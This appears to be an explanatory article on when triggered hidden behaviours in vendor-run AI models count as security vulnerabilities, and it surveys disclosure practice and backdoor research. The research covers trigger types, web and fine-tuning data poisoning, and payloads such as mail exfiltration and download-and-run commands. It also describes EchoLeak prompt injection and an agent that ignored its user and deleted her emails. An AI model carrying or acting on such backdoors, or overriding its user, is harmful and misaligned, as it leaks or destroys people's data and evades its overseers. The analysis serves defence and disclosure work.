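# When attacker-triggered hidden behaviours in deployed AI models count as security vulnerabilities

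## Vendor-run AI models and how their security flaws are reported

A backdoor in an AI model is, roughly, a behaviour that someone deliberately planted and that stays hidden until a particular input triggers it. Until then, the model works normally and passes its tests. Software engineers have dealt with similar hidden behaviour in ordinary programs for decades. They call a flaw that an attacker can exploit a vulnerability, and they have an established process for handling one. It is much less clear that the term and the process apply to AI models, especially when a company runs the model on its own servers and outsiders cannot inspect it. One company might classify a backdoor as a security vulnerability, while another might call the same behaviour bad output, blame a supplier, or deny that anything is wrong.

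### Training and weights

Developers train the model behind ChatGPT on examples rather than writing it instruction by instruction, as programmers write most software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of simple connected units in which every connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, developers run a huge number of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it on additional data, to make it better at one task, such as reading X-rays, or more useful in general. Fine-tuning changes the same weights but takes less computing power.

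Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to an input and don't change while people use it. Someone who suspects a problem in a conventional program can read its code to find the line responsible, but the weights contain no such line, and Bengio and colleagues write that researchers still understand the inner workings of models poorly. Many people can also influence the weights, because the training examples come from across the internet, hired workers clean and label them, and different companies sometimes carry out different stages of the work.

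### Models to download and models that a vendor runs

A model is vendor-operated when a company runs it on its own servers and users send inputs without receiving the weights. Anthropic, for example, keeps Claude's weights private, and customers use the model through a web page or by connecting their own programs to Anthropic's servers. A model with published weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, can be vendor-operated too. Anyone can download and fine-tune these models, but if a small firm runs one on its own servers as part of a product, the firm's customers can't look inside it any more than Claude's can.

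Users of a vendor-run AI model can only submit inputs and see the outputs, while the vendor monitors the traffic and can cut off their access. Someone who holds a model's weights can test it unobserved for as long as they like. A vendor that finds a flaw can fix it for all users at once, whereas a developer who has published weights cannot recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues add that such a developer cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update, and that anyone who has built a product on the model inherits its flaws. Only the vendor can repair a vendor-run model, and usually only the vendor can confirm the cause of a flaw, so an outsider who notices a problem has to persuade the vendor that it exists.

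### From chatbots to an email assistant

An AI model is one part of the product that people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, filters, web access and other software. If a system only displays text, it can cause damage only if the reader believes a wrong answer or pastes in bad code. An AI agent is a system in which the model can also use tools to send mail, edit files or run code with little supervision, so it can cause damage without the reader doing anything, even if its model has the same weights as a chatbot's. The model outputs text that amounts to "delete message 212", and the surrounding software recognises the command, carries it out with the user's own permissions, and returns the result to the model as new input.

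AI assistants can already act on a user's email. Microsoft's help page for Copilot in Outlook lists archiving, deleting, moving and copying messages among the tasks users can request, and Copilot then updates the mailbox automatically. In March 2026 Microsoft began offering some customers a version that lets them draft, edit and send a message without leaving the chat.

Suppose a company sells an email assistant and runs the model on its own servers. An accountant who uses it has given it permission to read, send, move and delete her mail. For months it sorts her inbox and drafts her replies well. Then a stranger sends her a message containing the words "the brass heron sleeps at noon". The assistant reads the message, forwards the last month of her mail to an outside address, and carries on as before. In a variant of this case, it deletes the mail instead. The stranger's message doesn't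 ask for either action. When a message contains "the brass heron sleeps at midnight" instead, the assistant files it correctly, as it does with ordinary mail.

The odd phrase is the trigger, and the forwarding or deleting is the payload. The stranger, who knew the phrase, is the attacker, and the accountant is the victim. We don't yet know how the behaviour got into the assistant, who put it there, or whether it is in the weights at all. The right name for the behaviour depends heavily on those details.

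Losing email to an AI agent does not by itself show that the agent has a security vulnerability. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, describes an agent that ignored commands from its user, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, and deleted hundreds of her emails. Yue tried several times to stop it remotely and in the end had to intervene physically. An attack could look much the same to the user, but the OECD entry records a malfunction, since no attacker chose when the deletion happened and no phrase would let a stranger cause it again for someone else.

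### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort harms to information by which of three properties they damage. The usual definitions of these properties are in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), published by NIST, the US government's standards institute.

Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the information. An assistant breaks it by forwarding a client's tax return to a stranger. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys the information. An assistant breaks it by swapping the bank details on an outgoing invoice. Availability means that people can get at their information and systems when they need them. An assistant breaks it by changing a setting that locks an accountant out of her mailbox for a day, even if no messages are lost.

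The forwarding version of the brass heron story is clearly a breach of confidentiality. The deleting version is a breach of integrity, since NIST's wording covers destruction as well as modification, and arguably of availability too. A chatbot that responds to the same phrase with a string of insults is harder to classify, because it has leaked nothing, altered nothing and locked nobody out. This matters because the usual definitions of a vulnerability rely on these three properties. One such definition is in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), which govern the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

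### What happens to a report of an ordinary flaw

An outside researcher might notice that a webmail site shows each message at a URL ending in a number, and that anyone can read other people's mail by changing the number. This is clearly a security flaw.

*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) describes what should happen next. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the guide with the US National Security Agency and partner bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. It is meant for online services as well as makers of installed software. Before any report arrives, the vendor should have published a policy that tells researchers what they may test and where to send reports, and promises not to sue those who act in good faith. The policy should limit researchers to the least intrusion needed to confirm the flaw, and it may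 forbid them to copy, edit or delete data. The researcher would therefore do well to open two accounts of her own and try to read one account's data from the other.

A researcher sends the vendor a summary and a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real. The vendor should acknowledge the report within a set time; CISA and its partners suggest two to three business days. Staff then triage the report by deciding whether it describes a real risk to the product and its users, and how severe that risk is, often using a standard scoring system. Fixing a serious flaw should take priority over work on new features. The developers write a fix, let the researcher check that it works, and look for other examples of the same mistake.

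The vendor then assigns a CVE ID, a public identifier that helps everyone confirm they are discussing the same vulnerability, and publishes an advisory. The advisory gives the flaw's severity, its root cause, any sign that attackers have already used it and, if the researcher agrees, her name. If the vendor runs a bug bounty, it may also pay her. CISA and its partners treat bounties as an option for vendors to consider.

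The vendor and the researcher usually agree on a publication date, and the researcher's side has some leverage. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, generally aims to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, with some room for negotiation. CISA and its partners are wary of long periods of secrecy because an attacker may independently find the same flaw in the meantime.

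In Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Lisa Olson of the company's security response centre recalls that for a long time cloud providers disclosed flaws they had found and fixed in their services only if customers had to act. The reasoning was that customers didn't need to know about a flaw if they had no update to install. Microsoft then announced that it would issue CVE IDs for critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers had to act.

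A flaw in an AI assistant has since been reported and fixed in this way. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, notes that the security firm Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 and that the fix was out by June. The flaw let an attacker make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out sensitive information without the user doing anything. According to SecurityWeek, a trade news site, Microsoft rated the flaw critical, gave it the identifier CVE-2025-32711, fixed it on its own servers and told customers they did not need to act. The harm is very close to that in the brass heron story, but the cause is different. EchoLeak relied on prompt injection, meaning that the attacker hid instructions in material that Copilot read, and Copilot followed them. Nobody had to plant anything in the model beforehand. EchoLeak therefore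 shows that the ordinary reporting process can handle an AI assistant that leaks mail, but it does not show that a vendor would treat a planted behaviour in the same way.

### What depends on the label

If the staff who triage a report decide that it does not describe a vulnerability, the fix on a deadline, the CVE ID and the advisory need not follow. Google's executives saw early on that AI would make triage harder. When the company first extended its bug bounty to generative AI, Richardson and Hansen (2023) wrote in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* that Google was taking a fresh look at how to categorise and report bugs.

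Who has to respond to a reported flaw depends on whether it is labelled a vulnerability or a content issue, a vendor's term for bad output that it handles outside its security process. Vulnerability reports go to a security team, and vendors that operate in the European Union have a legal duty to maintain a policy for receiving them. When Google opened a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025, it asked researchers to report content issues through the feedback function inside each product, "and not through the VRP", its vulnerability reward programme, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. There is a case for this, since Google wants such reports to include details of the model and the context, and does not think a bounty is the right format for them. However, CISA and its partners advise vendors to keep vulnerability reports out of customer support channels, where staff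 may overlook or undervalue them. A report of an attacker-triggered hidden behaviour could end up in a similar channel if it is mislabelled as a content issue.

Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability also affects how fast anyone acts and who hears about it. The time frames of two or three days for a reply and 45 days to publication apply to vulnerabilities, not to complaints about a model's answers. The accountant would benefit from an advisory even though she has no update to install. If a month of her mail went to a stranger, she has to be told before she can change passwords and warn her clients, as she may need to do.

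SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists a top reward of $20,000 for an attack that modifies a victim's account or data in one of Google's flagship products. The same attack on a second-tier product earns $15,000, and bonuses can raise a payment to $30,000. The programme pays nothing for content issues, so a researcher who has found a trigger phrase has a financial reason to argue that it is a security issue, whatever the merits.

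Vendors have their own reasons to define security vulnerabilities narrowly, and these grew stronger in 2026. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities under its separate bounty for open-source software. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) attributes this to a wave of invalid, AI-generated submissions that overwhelmed reviewers. GitHub had already split its own bounty into a public and a private scheme after a similar flood, as Hale (2026) reported in July in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. A claim that a model misbehaves when it reads one strange sentence is easy to make up and slow to check, so a tired reviewer will be tempted to send it elsewhere.

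## What makes a hidden behaviour a backdoor

To count as a backdoor in the sense used in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026), a hidden behaviour must have a trigger and a payload, the model must behave normally when the trigger is absent, and somebody must have planted the behaviour on purpose. If an assistant deletes mail after reading "the brass heron sleeps at noon", the phrase is the trigger and the deletion is the payload. Before calling this a backdoor, a reviewer still has to establish that the assistant behaves normally without the phrase and that somebody planted the behaviour deliberately.

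*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) fine-tunes a model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question and the answer agrees with the user's suggestion, right or wrong. After training, the model tells a user who guesses Quito that the answer is Lima, but agrees with the guess if "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question.

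*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, traces backdoor poisoning to BadNets, an attack on image classifiers that Gu and colleagues introduced in 2017. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class.

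A backdoor can be harmless. During pre-training, the developers of the language model Gaperon-8B planted a nine-token Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. (Tokens are the words or pieces of words in which models process text.) *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses this model to study how a trigger works inside a network, because the switch to French is harmless and easy to measure.

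### Two rates that measure a backdoor

The attack success rate, *a*, is the probability that the payload appears when the trigger is present. The false trigger rate, *f*, is the probability that it appears when the trigger is absent:

*a* = P(payload | trigger)

*f* = P(payload | no trigger)

Suppose a tester sends the email assistant 200 messages containing the brass heron sentence, and it deletes mail after 184 of them. She also sends 1,000 ordinary messages, and it deletes mail after 2. The deletion rate is *a* = 184/200 = 0.92 with the sentence and *f* = 2/1,000 = 0.002 without it, so the sentence makes deletion 460 times as frequent.

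Neither rate is enough on its own to identify a backdoor. An assistant that deletes mail after 92% of all messages also has *a* = 0.92, but it is just broken. Even when *f* is low, most deletions can be accidental, because triggers are rare. If a share *r* of all messages contains the trigger, the payload follows a share *ar* + *f*(1 − *r*) of them. With the sentence in one message per million, a million messages lead to about 2,000 accidental deletions and, on average, fewer than one triggered deletion, so a customer who loses mail has almost certainly encountered the ordinary fault. Those 2,000 deletions would also draw complaints, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden needs *f* to be no higher than the error rate of a model without the backdoor.

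Khilar checks for this kind of damage by measuring clean accuracy, the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly. It was about 0.88 in Khilar's models, and a stealthy backdoor leaves it unchanged. Clean accuracy is not the same as 1 − *f*, because a model can answer wrongly without producing the payload.

### How Google, Microsoft and NIST word it

Google's 2023 bug bounty criteria include a category for attackers who can "covertly change the behavior of a model" to trigger behaviours they defined in advance. Within that category, a backdoor is adversarial output or behaviour that an attacker can "reliably trigger via specific input" in a model that Google owns and operates. Google adds a condition about the victim's account or data, which limits what the bounty covers but doesn't change the meaning of "backdoor".

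As of November 2024, Microsoft's severity table for AI flaws had an entry for poisoning, which covered tampering with a model's architecture, training code, settings or training data. It mentioned backdoors only in an example, as unintended behaviour "that can be triggered by specific inputs".

In the NIST catalogue, Vassilev and colleagues define a backdoor poisoning attack as one that makes a model behave in a way the attacker chose when an input has a particular pattern. The attacker creates the pattern by inserting something into the input or changing it.

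| | Deliberate planting | Reliability | Specific input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | Required | Required, with no figure | Required |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Required | Not mentioned | Only in an example |
| Vassilev and colleagues, 2025 | Required | Not mentioned | Required, as a pattern |

All of them require somebody to have tampered with the model or its training. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) had earlier taken a similar approach in a guide for Microsoft staff on triaging security flaws in AI. They limited the guide to intentional, malicious behaviour, although the research behind it also covered accidental failures.

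Only Google asks for reliability, and the definition probably doesn't need it. Suppose a trigger works one time in five. A stranger who sends the accountant five messages then has a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵), if the attempts are independent. Sending email costs almost nothing, so an unreliable trigger may be good enough for the attacker. A reliability requirement makes more sense as a rule about evidence, since a vendor can hardly investigate an effect it can't reproduce.

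Vassilev and colleagues also define "trojan", a near-synonym, and add that its trigger must be rare in normal use so that users don't become suspicious. In the formula above, this means *r* must be small. Many published triggers would probably not meet this requirement.

### What can serve as a trigger

The simplest trigger is a string that hardly anyone would type by accident, but planting one does not guarantee that it works. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the training data of four models, each with about 7 billion weights, and compared several kinds of trigger. One was the meaningless token "mn", inserted at random in the style of BadNets. When the models sorted news stories into categories, "mn" produced the attacker's category in 59% to 98% of cases. When the task was following instructions and the payload was a fixed response, it worked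 at most 1% of the time. By the definition above, the second case is a failed attempt at a backdoor.

In the same comparison, when the instruction began with "Current year: 2024", the payload appeared in 98.6% to 99.25% of cases on the instruction task. This trigger is a fixed string that names a year, so the result doesn't show that a model could work out the date from the news it reads and change its behaviour accordingly. That kind of behaviour would be far harder to find by searching for odd phrases.

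An ordinary word can be a trigger too. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses "dormant", which works as a trigger only if the model itself has used it earlier in the conversation. The attacker asks an innocent question, such as one about volcanoes or bank accounts, that is likely to make the model use the word. If it does, it will then comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. With 5% of the training examples poisoned, compliance after the word had appeared ranged from 84% to 100% across four models.

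Those figures don't account for how often the first step fails. The innocent questions drew out "dormant" only 22% to 60% of the time, so the whole attack succeeded in roughly 22% to 56% of attempts. The results also show how much *f* depends on which untriggered inputs a tester picks. One model, Gemma, refused 99% of harmful requests that followed an unrelated conversation, but only 83% when the attacker had asked a question meant to draw out "dormant" and the word hadn't appeared. Tests of the brass heron sentence should therefore include near misses, such as the version that ends in "midnight", as well as everyday mail.

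A trigger that is a common word is more likely to set off the hidden behaviour by accident. "Dormant" appeared in about 1 in 500 exchanges in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, while "petrichor" appeared in about 1 in 24,000. An attacker can get round this by requiring several common words together. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) trained agents to react when a question contained, for example, both "OBS" and "Twitch", in any position. Many people who stream video games would mention both when asking for help. The agent answers the question, but it also looks up the user's stored details, such as name, location and contact information, and sends them to the attacker's server disguised as a web search.

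The victim supplies the trigger unknowingly here, and also when the trigger is a topic. Das and colleagues planted negative attitudes to abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI in a version of Meta's Llama 2, so that any question on one of these topics would draw a slanted answer. Another model scored the answers for negativity from 0 to 1. The clean model averaged 0.13, and the most effective attack raised this to about 0.5. Attempts to plant a positive slant barely worked, with a best score of 0.10, perhaps because the clean model was already positive. Slant is a matter of degree, so *a* and *f* are undefined until someone decides how negative an answer must be to count as the payload.

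Writing style can also trigger a payload. In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues rewrote 364 training instructions in an emotional style, such as hostile and impatient or humble and submissive, without changing the task, and paired them with the attacker's response. The trained model then produced the payload in response to more than 99% of emotional instructions. In a separate test on 200 instructions, the rate was 93% to 99% depending on the emotion, and it fell to 0% when the researchers rewrote the same instructions neutrally.

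This trigger has no sharp boundary. Adding emoji to a neutral instruction set off the payload 31% of the time, and adding capitals, repeated punctuation and emoji together did so 45% of the time. Khilar suspects that the same is true of string triggers, and that training a model on one trigger also makes close variants of it work. If so, a researcher who finds a trigger may have found only one of several variants that work, and not necessarily the one the attacker intended.

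A trigger can be the length of a conversation rather than its wording. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) trained four models to behave normally for eight replies and to give a fixed response from the ninth reply onwards, whatever the user had typed. On average, the models gave the fixed response in 98.10% of the replies where they were trained to, and in 0.04% of the others. A tester who starts a new conversation for every question would almost never see it.

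An agent can come across a trigger while it works, without the user typing it. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes tests on coding agents in which the phrase "cf7731trigger" appeared in a file's name or contents, never in the user's request. The agent found it while doing a harmless job, such as listing and explaining the files in a project. To check that the phrase itself set off the behaviour, rather than one particular tool, the tests covered several projects and several of the agent's tools for listing, reading and searching files, with 20 runs for each project and condition. Similarly, the accountant in the brass heron story never types the trigger sentence, and the assistant finds it in her inbox.

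Authors group these forms differently. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey, separates explicit triggers, such as characters or sentences, from implicit ones, such as style or sentence structure. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a topic or a style as "triggerless". The label is unfortunate because a topic is still a condition that triggers the payload.

The official definitions were clearly written for triggers that are strings. In the ninth-reply experiment the attacker sends nothing, so it is a stretch to say that an attacker triggers the behaviour "via specific input". A ninth reply also doesn't fit NIST's idea of a pattern that someone inserts into an input. Microsoft's entry fits best, because it focuses on the tampering and mentions the trigger only in an example.

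### Jailbreaks, adversarial examples, prompt injection and glitch tokens

A model can misbehave on a particular input for several other reasons, and in each case the model is as its developers trained it.

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get round restrictions on a model's output by exploiting tendencies the model already has, such as its readiness to follow instructions. For example, the user might tell it to play a character who has no rules. The categories can overlap because "jailbreak" describes an effect and "backdoor" a cause. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker can poison training data so that a chosen word or phrase acts as a universal jailbreak, and the "dormant" attack does much the same thing.

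An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model go wrong, without changing the model itself. For language models, an attacker can search automatically for a string that gets the desired response whatever else the input contains. Researchers call these strings "universal adversarial triggers", which is confusing because nobody has planted a behaviour in the model for them to trigger.

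The brass heron sentence contains no request of any kind, whereas the hidden text in a prompt injection, such as the EchoLeak attack, includes an open or disguised request for the harmful action. Rewording the message is therefore a rough way to tell a backdoor trigger from a prompt injection. "Forward last month's mail to this address" may well still work when reworded, but a planted string usually has to be nearly exact. The check fails for backdoors that respond to a topic or a style, since these also survive rewording.

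A glitch token is an accident of how developers build a model's vocabulary. They may build the vocabulary from one body of text and train the model on another, so that a few tokens rarely appear in training and the model responds to them erratically. The best-known case is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that some of OpenAI's GPT-3 models could not repeat when asked. A specific input triggers a surprising output, but nobody chose that output. Google's 2023 criteria have a separate category for inputs that lead to a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output", and exclude cases with no convincing way to harm Google or its users.

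### A string that works as well as a planted trigger

Suppose a stranger runs an automated search on a model that anyone can download, and finds a string of nonsense characters that also works on the accountant's assistant. This is realistic because Vassilev and colleagues report that universal adversarial triggers can transfer from open-weight models to closed ones. The assistant deletes mail after 184 of 200 messages with the string and after 2 of 1,000 without it, the same rates as for the brass heron sentence.

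This is not a backdoor by the definition, because the stranger found the weakness and nobody put it there. But an outside researcher can't tell that from the rates and has little other evidence. Even the vendor may struggle to tell. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the training data, unless one makes further assumptions about the attack. Testing the string on an unrelated model can help. A planted phrase should work only on models that had the poisoned training, while a string found by search may work more widely. The test isn't decisive, because some strings found by search don't transfer and several companies may have trained on the same poisoned web pages.

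An attacker can also combine the two methods. In an attack called TrojNN, the attacker works out a promising trigger from a trained network and then retrains the network to respond to it. The result is a backdoor because the retraining is deliberate tampering, even though the weakness was partly there already.

In the accountant's case, it hardly matters whether the trigger was planted or found. Microsoft gives its top rating, Critical, to altered inputs that let an attacker take another user's data or act on that user's behalf without a click, and also to poisoning when the model makes decisions that affect other users. The distinction matters much more when the payload is only text. Microsoft rates a planted phrase that makes a chatbot insult its users as Critical poisoning, because other users see the output, but treats a string that someone found with the same effect as a content-related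 issue. The rating then depends on the model's history, which the person reporting the flaw usually cannot see, so the vendor has good reason to investigate the cause before labelling the flaw.

### A phrase that a model learned from the web

Suppose hobbyists have posted a jailbreak phrase on hundreds of public web pages, along with the forbidden answers it got from an older chatbot. A company trains a new model on text that includes those pages. The model learns that forbidden answers follow the phrase, so it complies whenever a user types the phrase and otherwise refuses as it should.

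This is closer to a backdoor than the nonsense string is, because the behaviour comes from the training data and the model has learned to link a trigger to a payload. But nobody meant to change the model. The hobbyists wanted to show other people a trick. If one of them had posted the same pages hoping that a company would train on them, that would have been poisoning and the result would have been a backdoor, even though the pages, the weights and both rates could be identical.

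Intent is hard to establish, but there is a practical argument for making the definition of a backdoor depend on it. Someone who plants one phrase on purpose may have planted others, and knows how to use them, so the vendor has to look for an attacker and check where the rest of its training data came from. If the phrase got in by accident, the vendor can concentrate on that phrase and on filtering similar pages. The argument against is that once the phrase is public, anybody can exploit it, so users face the same danger either way.

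Both arguments are sound, but one concerns the word "backdoor" and the other "vulnerability". "Backdoor" describes how a behaviour got into a model, so intent belongs in its definition. In ordinary software, a vulnerability doesn't have to be intentional, and most flaws are programmers' mistakes. If a vendor shows that nobody planted a behaviour, it has ruled out a backdoor but still has to decide whether the behaviour is a vulnerability.

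## How an attacker plants a triggered behaviour and sets it off

Planting a backdoor and setting it off are separate steps, often months apart, and each needs its own threat model (a description of who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they want). The stranger needs only the accountant's email address to set off the brass heron behaviour. Planting it is much harder, because somebody must influence the assistant's weights. The stranger needn't be the person who planted it, since anyone who learns the phrase can use it.

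The methods for planting a triggered behaviour differ mainly in the access they require. Someone with no connection to the vendor can publish text and hope it ends up in the training data. A contractor or data supplier can tamper with the smaller datasets that developers use for fine-tuning. Someone who publishes models can release a tampered one for others to build on. An insider or intruder with write access to the vendor's stored weights can change them directly.

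### Poisoned pages on the public web

Anyone who can publish a web page might contribute to a model's pre-training text. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of that text, such as 0.1%. If so, large models would be fairly safe, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to publish more to reach that percentage.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at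 random positions. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a real document, continued with the trigger, which was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and ended with 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learns the pattern writes gibberish after the trigger. To measure this, the researchers used perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*th of *N* tokens, then

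perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack didn't work on any model.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. At the 0.1% that earlier work assumed, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 such documents for the largest model. In Anthropic's published charts, 250 documents raised the smallest model's perplexity by about 240, roughly half as much as for the larger ones. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460. But extra clean text did not dilute the poison, which undermines the assumption that an attacker needs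 a fixed share of the data. When Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German, the result again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share.

The payload in the main experiment does little harm. When the trigger appears, the model outputs gibberish, but it doesn't leak or change anyone's data. Anthropic suggests that someone could put such a trigger on a website to make models useless when they retrieve its content. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it right after pre-training, without first training each model to be an assistant. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for larger models, or for harder payloads such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety training. Souly and colleagues also say they did not demonstrate an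 end-to-end attack, because they did not show that the backdoor would survive the later training a real product goes through.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a much more dangerous payload. They trained three models with the Qwen3 design, the largest with 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. When the trigger appears, the agent issues a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so a payload of a few words lets them do anything the agent has permission to do.

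The largest model produced the payload for 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic" in the user's own request, and for 10.5% when it was a string of rare punctuation marks in material attached to the task. These percentages are higher than the attack success rate *a* defined earlier would be, and don't measure the risk from a single email, because Hu and colleagues ran every prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the payload appeared at least once. If every run is equally likely to produce the payload, the same arithmetic as for the stranger's five emails converts 92.7% to about 8% per run and 10.5% to about 0.35%. The real averages will be higher because some prompts are easier for the attacker than others.

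The wording of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some imitated conversations in which an agent sees the trigger and issues the command. Others were technical notes that stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact. When the trigger was the file path, the imitated conversations worked on 3.2% of prompts and the notes on 92.7%. The notes are also harder for vendors to filter out of their data, because a filter can look for the format of a conversation, but a poisoned note looks like an ordinary technical note.

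A dangerous payload also seems to need far more poison than gibberish does. At 0.1%, Hu and colleagues added about 500,000 short documents. When they cut this to 2,500, the payload appeared for 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 runs each. Those 2,500 documents hold about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the earlier study, so the harmful command rarely appeared even with enough poisoned text to reliably produce gibberish. The comparison is rough because the 1.4% figure comes from a single model with the weaker trigger, and Hu and colleagues did not test how few documents the file path would need.

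Getting the text into the training data may be harder than writing it. Anthropic considers this the attacker's main limitation, and points out that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied the public discussion areas of websites, where strangers can add text to pages they don't own. They developed a way to estimate how much planted text would remain after a developer collected and filtered the pages, and concluded that this route is feasible too.

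### Poisoned fine-tuning data and feedback

Developers usually choose their fine-tuning data privately, so an outsider can't poison it just by posting something online. Souly and colleagues note that much of this data comes from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning web pages.

Models also learn to refuse harmful requests during fine-tuning, and an attacker can plant an exception. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted one through the ratings that people give to a model's answers. Developers typically ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and then adjust the main model so that its answers score well. Rando and Tramèr poisoned the preference data so that harmful answers would score well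 when the trigger was present. This made the trigger a universal jailbreak that works with any harmful request, so whoever knows it doesn't have to find a new trick each time. To plant one, an attacker needs to be among the people who rate answers. If a vendor trained on ratings from its own users, anyone with an account could supply some of those ratings.

Souly and colleagues later planted the same kind of backdoor by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on written examples of ordinary tasks, harmful questions paired with refusals, and harmful questions ending in a trigger paired with full answers. As in pre-training, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model still refused harmful questions that contained no trigger or only a similar-looking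 one.

An attacker can poison an agent's training data with records of actions rather than answers. *SilentCall* (2026) inserted one extra tool call into ordinary conversations between a user and an agent and changed nothing else. Fine-tuning on these conversations was enough to make the backdoor reliable and hard to notice. Further training that rewarded the model for making the malicious call at the right moments did not make the trigger more reliable when the model always chose its most likely output.

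*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of planting a backdoor in agents that browse the web or handle customer requests. The agents used open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and the backdoor made them send a user's confidential information to the attacker's server. In the simplest case, the attacker poses as a data supplier and provides records of an agent at work, a few of which contain the trigger and the leak. A small number of poisoned records was enough to make the agent leak data in over 80% of tasks, and it still did its normal work well.

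An attacker can also poison training data without access to the dataset. Many developers collect training data by recording a strong "teacher" agent as it works on websites, then fine-tune a cheaper model on the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions and a trigger in the pages that the teacher visited. The teacher followed the instructions, and its mistakes went into the training data. This produced 200 poisoned records among about 4,000 in one test, and 1,242 among about 54,000 in another. A prompt injection against the teacher thus becomes a backdoor in a different model. The attacker needs only control of a page that the teacher visits and some knowledge of which actions the agent can take, because a command that the surrounding software doesn't accept would do nothing.

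### Models and datasets from a supplier

Many companies start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, that someone else has published. An attacker can publish a checkpoint that already has a backdoor and wait for others to fine-tune it and sell the result. Boisvert and colleagues also tested this attack, and the backdoor still worked after fine-tuning on clean data.

Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues studied this kind of supply-chain attack on coding agents in *Trained to betray*, which Microsoft published on 12 November 2026. The attacks target post-training, the stages after pre-training in which a developer turns a general model into a useful agent. Minnich and colleagues report that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which a machine runs code of an attacker's choosing. This is a serious payload for a coding agent because running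 commands is a normal part of its job.

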